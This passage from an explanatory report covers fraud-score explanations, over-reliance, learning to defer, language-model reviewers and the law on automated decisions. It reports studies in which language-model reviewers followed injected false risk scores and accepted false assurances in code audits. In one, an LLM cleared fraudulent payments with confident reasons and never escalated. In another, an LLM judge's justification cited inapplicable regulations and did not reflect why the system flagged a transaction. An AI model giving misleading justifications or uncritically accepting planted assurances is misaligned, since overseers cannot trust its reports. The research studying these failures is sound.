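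*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats checking an AI's answer as a trade-off between effort and benefit. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. This may be why feature lists from LIME and TreeSHAP didn't help the merchant's analysts. No one has tested the Rwandan design with analysts, so its account history might not help them either.

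A reason such as "unusual activity" also depends on the comparison group. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) found that the ranking of features behind an alert about an employee changed depending on which employees she was compared with. It recommends recording the comparison group with the alert. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether late-night logins are unusual for this person, for her department or for the whole company.

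Software can also point directly to the evidence. *FraudShield* (2026) describes a 200-questionnaire survey in which 97% of people recognised a scam when the suspicious words were highlighted, compared with 76% without highlights. However, people who distrust anything highlighted would also recognise the scam, so a trial for investigators would need to include honest messages with misleading highlights.

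### Reasons written by language models

Explanations written by language models may be easier to read than a list of inputs, but trials so far give little reason to think they lead to better decisions.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, 2026) reports a large experiment in which people saw an AI's prediction with or without a written explanation. The explanations made people rely on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The more persuasive ones may also have slowed people down and made them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, although that analysis was exploratory. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested written analyses on people predicting incomes and reoffending, and found no significant change in accuracy or reliance.

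Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used language models in place of human readers to judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without prose based on SHAP values. The prose didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks. When the models estimated how far off a forecast was, accuracy was 41.7% with the SHAP values and performance figures alone and 39.2% with prose added. The prose also made the models worse at detecting when abnormal inputs made a forecast unreliable. This is a warning for fraud teams, who need to notice when a model gets unfamiliar inputs, but language models may not react to prose as people do.

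Very little evidence comes from fraud work itself. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation, and only three included evidence from people who used or reviewed the output.

### Whether the written reasons match the score

A written reason can fail to reflect a score in two ways. First, the prose can misreport the list of influential inputs. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses the kind of comparison with SHAP values described earlier and sends mismatches back for correction.

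The second problem is that the model that writes the explanation may have little influence on the decision. In the Bitcoin system that Chaughule and colleagues audited, a language-model judge writes a justification that cites regulations, but a separate fixed rule can flag a transaction based on the risk score of a wallet involved. The team reran cases with different combinations of components switched off to measure how each affected the outcome, and attributed about 94% of the credit for flags to the fixed rule. Most of the judge's own flags were on legitimate transactions, and a later step cancelled them. An investigator who read the justification would therefore learn the judge's assessment, but usually not why the system had flagged the transaction. The judge also cited regulations that didn't apply, and the system's citation check accepted them.

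Chaughule and colleagues found a similar problem in a published system that detects computer attacks. A detector selects suspicious activity, and a language model writes a report on it. They gave the language model all 26 candidate cases, including 18 harmless ones, and it described every case as an attack. They used a small model instead of the original one, so the published system may do better. But if the language model describes every case as an attack, its reports don't help investigators tell which of the detector's flags are false alarms.

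A language model that makes the decision itself can also explain it wrongly. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the parts of a question that most affect a model's answer with the parts that its explanation mentions. The two don't always match, even when the explanation is plausible. A fraud team could run a similar test, for example by changing the delivery address in a case and checking whether the verdict changes as the explanation implies.

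### Sending each case to the right reviewer

*Learning to defer* uses software to assign each case to either the model or a particular reviewer. The software estimates how likely the model and each reviewer are to get the case wrong, then assigns cases to minimize the total expected harm from mistakes without overloading any reviewer.

Suppose a merchant has three payments and two analysts, each with time for one payment. The model has to decide the third. The table shows the expected cost of mistakes for each possible assignment:

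| | Model | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment 1 | $20 | $5 | $12 |
| Payment 2 | $18 | $4 | $16 |
| Payment 3 | $6 | $5 | $9 |

Analyst A is the best judge of all three. A simple rule would give her payment 1, where the model does worst, and give payment 2 to analyst B, for a total cost of $27. But analyst B is fairly good at payments like the first and poor at ones like the second, so swapping the analysts would lower the total to $22. Leaving everything to the model would cost $44.

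To train such a system, researchers need to know how different analysts would decide the same cases, but companies rarely publish that data. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) therefore introduced a synthetic dataset on bank-account fraud, with decisions from 50 simulated analysts who have different biases and pay attention to different features. It also set limits on the analysts' workloads and compared methods in 300 scenarios. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* then presented a method that assigns a whole set of cases at once, as in the example, and needs only limited data about each analyst.

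Later work has dropped some of the simplifications. Zeimarani and colleagues cite a system called FALCON that accounts for analysts getting tired. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) estimates each reviewer's abilities while the system is running instead of relying on a fixed set of past decisions. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a language model handles cases by default, and the penalty for sending one to a person is higher when the experts are already busy. The system learns only from the cases it sends to people, and only after those people finish reviewing them.

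Learning to defer could reduce the damage from over-reliance by giving analysts the cases they are likely to judge better than the model. But this depends on analysts judging those cases for themselves. An error rate estimated from decisions an analyst made without a score may no longer hold once she sees one. Simulated analysts aren't influenced by scores unless researchers program them to be, so the method needs a trial with real analysts.

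### When the reviewer is a language model

Some systems have a language model do the review, and it can over-rely on a score too. Chaughule and colleagues inserted false risk scores into 76 sets of evidence, and all four language models they tested followed those scores. The transaction data was anonymous, so the models had little other evidence to use. Stronger models decided correctly when the evidence stated the facts explicitly.

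A language model can also be wrong when it overrules the score. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave a language model 60 simulated payments with middling scores, half of them fraudulent. It could look up each payment's details, its score with SHAP values, the accounts' connections, and similar past cases. It got 65.0% right, compared with 71.7% for flagging every score of 0.5 or more. With so few payments, that gap could easily be chance. The model overruled the score eight times, always to clear a payment, and six of those payments were fraudulent. Each time, it gave a coherent reason based on the payment's similarity to a legitimate one. It could have escalated doubtful cases but never did. Sharma used Llama 3.3 70B, an old model by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

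Liu and Gao reported a much larger test from computer security in *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026). They asked language models to look for flaws in code and gave them notes from a program that analyses code without running it. Some notes were deliberately false. False assurances described a safety check that wasn't in the code, and false alarms described an existing check as missing. The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

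False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The models usually responded to a false alarm by looking for the supposedly missing check and finding it, but they often accepted an assurance without checking it. Bono saw a similar pattern in human security analysts, who followed the software's mistakes mainly when it wrongly called an email harmless. When Liu and Gao explicitly asked one model to verify the notes, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

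They then tried several ways to make this model look:

| Change to the task | Accuracy on flawed code with false assurances |
|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify | Rose from 64% to 82%, but only from 38% to 45% on new code |
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | Rose 11 points, not significant |
| Print the relevant line of code beside each note | No effect |
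| Judge the code first, then read the notes | Rose 5 points |
| Verify each note in a separate step and remove the refuted ones | Rose 6 points |
| Verify each note in a separate step and show which ones the code contradicts | Rose from 54% to 66% on new code |

The first instruction seemed to work very well at first, but when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new code, the gain was no longer significant. A team that tries several prompts on a few dozen old cases and keeps the best one could easily be misled in the same way. Deciding first did little to protect the model from false notes or to improve the final decisions of Agudo's volunteers. The last method worked best, but it doubles the number of calls to the model, and the gain for a second model was only six points and not significant.

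In fraud review, an assurance might be a note that the customer has used the same delivery address before. A separate step could check the note against the order history before the reviewer sees it. A low score with no explanation is also an assurance, but it contains no specific claim to check, so the reviewer would need outside evidence, such as from a call to the customer.

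## What the law requires of decisions based on a score

In some cases, the law requires an organisation to check more than the score. The laws differ on when a score counts as the decision, what reasons the organisation must give the affected person, and what a human reviewer must be able to do.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automatically declining a single $100 purchase probably isn't significant enough, but refusing a benefit usually is.

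An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it and sets out safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise, but the preamble doesn't itself authorise anything. A fraud team using the second exception therefore needs a separate law that does.

Many organisations buy their scores from somebody else, which makes it harder to say who took the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculates scores, but it cited trade secrecy and wouldn't reveal which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It also said that its customers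 made the actual decisions.

The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank that received a poor score refused the loan in almost all cases. The Court also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because the lender would have to give reasons that only the agency had, and the agency would have no duty to disclose them. An investigator who receives only a score from a vendor is in the same position as the lender.

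The ruling concerns credit, but its reasoning also seems to cover a fraud vendor whose customers close nearly every account it flags. It probably doesn't cover the large online merchant's review band, where analysts who saw the score rejected fewer than one payment in five. The Dutch childcare authorities suspended payments as soon as their model flagged a family, so under this test the flag counted as the decision, regardless of what an official concluded later.

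The Court didn't say how often a recipient must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on that score. A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't prove that reviewers are copying it. To show that its reviewers decide for themselves, an organisation needs better evidence than the agreement rate, such as a record of what each reviewer checked.

### What counts as an explanation

If a decision falls under Article 22, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't afford it. The information she later got from the assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, suggested that her credit was very good.

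The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be short and clear enough for her to understand which of her data the company used, so that she can contest the result. Neither the formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. The duty applies even if the company uses a complicated model, such as a neural network.

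Some of the explanations described earlier might not show what was "actually applied". Two post-hoc methods can list mostly different features for the same payment, and it isn't clear which list would satisfy the Court. A language model's justification would be easier to reject if a fixed rule had produced the flag, as in the Bitcoin system.

This right to an explanation may not cover the score's logic if a human reviewer really makes the decision, because Article 22 then no longer applies. The person can still ask for a copy of her data, which according to the Court includes the credit profile itself, so she might learn that she scored 0.91 but not why.

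### Which fraud detection is "high-risk" under the AI Act

Vendors often say that the EU's AI Act treats all fraud detection as high-risk, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban. The text doesn't support this. Annex III of the Act contains an exhaustive list of high-risk uses, and most fraud detection isn't on it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples that help to sort the common cases:

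| System | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score for card payments | No | Not a listed use |
| Bot detector on a social network | No | Not a listed use |
| Tool that finds forged documents in loan applications | No | Exception for detecting financial fraud |
| Credit score that also looks for some fraud | Yes | Fraud detection isn't its main purpose |
| Money-laundering alerts | Usually no | Not a listed use, unless tied to a credit assessment |
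| Fraud flags on applications for public benefits | Yes | They affect access to an essential benefit |
| Police profiling of people in a fraud investigation | Yes | Listed under law enforcement |

The exception for financial fraud belongs to the entry on credit scoring, so it applies only to systems that might otherwise count as credit scoring. The law firm William Fry points out that the entry on life and health insurance has no such exception. An insurer's system for assessing risk and setting prices therefore stays high-risk even if it also detects fraud, unless the fraud detection is a separate system.

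The Act treats public benefits much more strictly. In one of the Commission's examples, software looks for signs of fraud in benefit applications and passes flagged ones to a case handler, who decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission considers the software high-risk even though a person makes the decision, because a flag can lead to extra scrutiny, delay or refusal. The Act doesn't apply to the British benefits department's decisions about British claimants, but if it did, the department's defence that people always make the final decision would not change the classification.

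The guidelines are a draft and aren't binding. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation, but national regulators are expected to follow the Commission's approach.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that July postponed them. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already in use by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even without such changes. A private insurer could therefore keep an old model outside the rules for years by leaving its design largely unchanged, which is an unfortunate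 incentive in a field where models go out of date quickly.

### What the AI Act expects of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, disregard or override its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that this is the only psychological bias the Act names.

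They also argue that the duty falls on the wrong organisation, or at least on only one of those that should bear it. The provider, which builds the system, has to make awareness possible. The deployer, which uses it, has to appoint competent overseers, but it also sets the workload and targets, which can cause over-reliance too. A provider could put a good warning on the screen and still have no control over whether the analyst has 40 seconds or ten minutes for each case.

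Awareness is also a weak requirement, since knowing that the software could be wrong didn't stop analysts in the phishing trial from missing threats. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a regulator would struggle to prove that automation bias had occurred, because it often can't establish what the right decision was. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on over-reliance. Those standards are late, and only one, on quality management, had come out by October 2026.

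A score without an explanation makes it hard to meet even the modest requirements of Article 14. A reviewer can override a score of 0.91 by pressing a button, but she needs other evidence to decide whether to override it.

### Duties on social media platforms

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that suspends an account or limits the visibility of its posts for breaking the rules must generally send the user a statement of reasons. This applies whether or not a score counts as the decision. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied, and whether it used automation, and it must be specific enough for the user to challenge the decision. Deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which includes a lot of ordinary spam, is exempt. The Act also makes platforms publish error rates.

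Under Article 20, all but the smallest platforms must give users at least six months to complain about a decision, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't leave them entirely to software. The first decision can still be fully automatic under this Act, so a wrongly suspended user may not reach a person until she complains.

### The UK and the US

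British data protection law used to contain its own version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules, which let organisations automate most significant decisions if the people affected can find out about them, contest them and ask for human intervention. A decision counts as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

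Benefit claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal, according to Counsel magazine. This right is less useful for Universal Credit advances, because claimants generally can't appeal a refusal to a tribunal. A 1998 law lets computers make benefit decisions but presumes that a person is responsible for them. An official who always follows a score could be acting unlawfully by "fettering" her discretion, which means giving up a judgement the law requires her to make.

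A British bank that refuses a payment must tell the customer and, if possible, give the reasons, unless that would be unlawful, for example because it would tip off a suspected money launderer. Since October 2024, banks have also been able to delay some outgoing payments for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster has tricked the customer. A score might provide such grounds if the bank knows how often similar scores were right.

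The US has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, but declining a single card purchase at the checkout normally doesn't trigger this duty. Recipients of public benefits have stronger protection under the Constitution. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients its reasons and a hearing before it stops their payments. The Court later allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing, so the timing of the hearing depends on the benefit.

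### Does secrecy protect detection?

Agencies and companies argue that explaining a fraud score teaches fraudsters how to beat it. This argument is stronger for fraud scores than for credit scores. A loan applicant who learns that she would have been approved with fewer missed payments can improve her score by paying her bills, which also makes her a safer borrower. But if a merchant tells a fraudster that his order would have gone through with a local delivery address, he can find one, and the order will still be fraudulent. The kind of explanation the CJEU suggested, which tells people what change would have altered the result, is therefore also the most useful kind for fraudsters.

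An organisation can explain one decision without publishing its model. For example, it can tell a claimant that its records show her living at two addresses, so that she can correct a mistake, without revealing how many points that added to her score. Some signs, such as a five-year purchase history, are also hard to fake even if everybody knows about them. Secrecy also makes detection worse, because nobody outside the organisation can point out that a risk factor is based on bad data.

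In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU held that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access to information whenever a trade secret was at stake. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling doesn't fully settle the argument about fraudsters, because the GDPR separately lets countries restrict these rights by law to prevent crime, provided the restrictions are necessary and proportionate.

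A Dutch court considered that argument more directly in 2020. The case concerned SyRI, a system that combined government records to identify people at higher risk of benefit or tax fraud. The government wouldn't reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could verify how the system worked.

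An American court took a different approach in 2017, in a case about Houston teachers whose jobs depended on secret performance scores. The judge let their due-process claim go ahead because the teachers had no way to check the scores. He suggested that the vendor could keep its trade secrets, and that the remedy would be to stop the school district from using secret scores for such serious decisions. A benefits agency that buys a secret fraud score could face the same remedy.

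### A reviewer with a score of 0.91

Suppose a reviewer at a large social network opens the account of a freelance photographer in Vienna. The bot detector has scored it 0.91, above the threshold of 0.80. The screen shows no reasons. The photographer gets most of her clients through the account, so losing it would probably affect her significantly enough for Article 22.

If the reviewer closed the account because of the score alone, that would probably be unlawful. Her involvement would be a formality, so the platform would need one of the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Even with an exception, it would owe the photographer an explanation that the reviewer couldn't give. The statement of reasons required by the Digital Services Act would also be a problem, because "our system gave you a high score" contains no fact that the photographer could dispute.

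The reviewer can lawfully leave the account open while she investigates. She can read its posts, examine its login records, ask the team that runs the detector what raised the score, or escalate the case. She can also ask the photographer to confirm that she runs the account. But locking the account until the photographer answers is already a suspension, so the platform must give a separate statement of reasons for it.

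If the login records show that the photographer schedules her posts with a common marketing tool, the reviewer can clear her. If they show instead that one device controls this account and 40 others with invented names, the reviewer has good grounds to close the account and can cite this fact in the notice.
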